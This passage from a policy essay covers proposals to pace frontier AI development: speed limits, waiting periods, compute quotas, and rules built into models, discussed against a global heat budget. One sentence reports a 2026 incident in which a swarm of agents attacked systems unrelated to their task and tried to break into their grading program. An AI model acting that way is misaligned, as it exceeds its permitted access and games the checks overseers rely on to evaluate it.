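In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, setting shared limits among democratic countries on the rate of unchecked AI progress, and attempting global coordination.

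Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

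Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that 14-day waits would add only 84 days over six generations of models. Another mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, told *Scientific American* earlier in the year that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample, but it does not bind any competitor.

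The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published stronger options. One proposal in its *How to pace the US frontier* would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Another would make them use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The group's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

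These waiting periods and computing quotas restrict how companies develop models, but they don't limit factories, mines, land use or waste heat. The 70% rule could make more AI available to industrial companies, because they are customers too. Slowing industry is not the aim, since Amodei counts much faster economic growth among AI's benefits and rejects a pause.

Pacing could still help by postponing the date when AI can run factories without people. If a law required a 90-day wait for each of Häggström's six generations, governments would gain about 18 months to prepare a heat budget or protect land. But once the factories started to multiply, they would double as quickly as without the delay. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats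 take control of Congress in January.

### Rules inside the models

Developers can also try to build limits into the AI systems themselves. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to weigh harm to third parties and society, and to respect what they inherit and cannot replace, including in the natural world. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to accumulate computing power or other resources as an end in itself and to limit the side effects of their work. A model that reliably followed either document would not be indifferent to the harm its work could cause.

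AI agents are still unreliable. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them.

Even a model that followed its rules perfectly might approve projects that together were harmful. A 1-gigawatt data center adds about two millionths of a watt of heat per square meter of Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by less than two millionths of a degree. A model would be right to treat this harm as negligible, but about 500,000 such projects would exhaust the heat budget.

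If a model refused such projects, customers might just switch to a competitor's model, or download a publicly released one and train it not to refuse. Even if only 10% of models accepted the projects, competition would favor those models.

Shared rules would have more effect if a few developers supplied the AI that ran most of industry, because the same limit in all their models could work almost like a treaty. Models could also make a legal cap easier to enforce by refusing to falsify a meter reading or to build a power plant without a license. With a cap in place, a model would only have to check whether a project had a permit, rather than estimate how one more data center would affect the planet.
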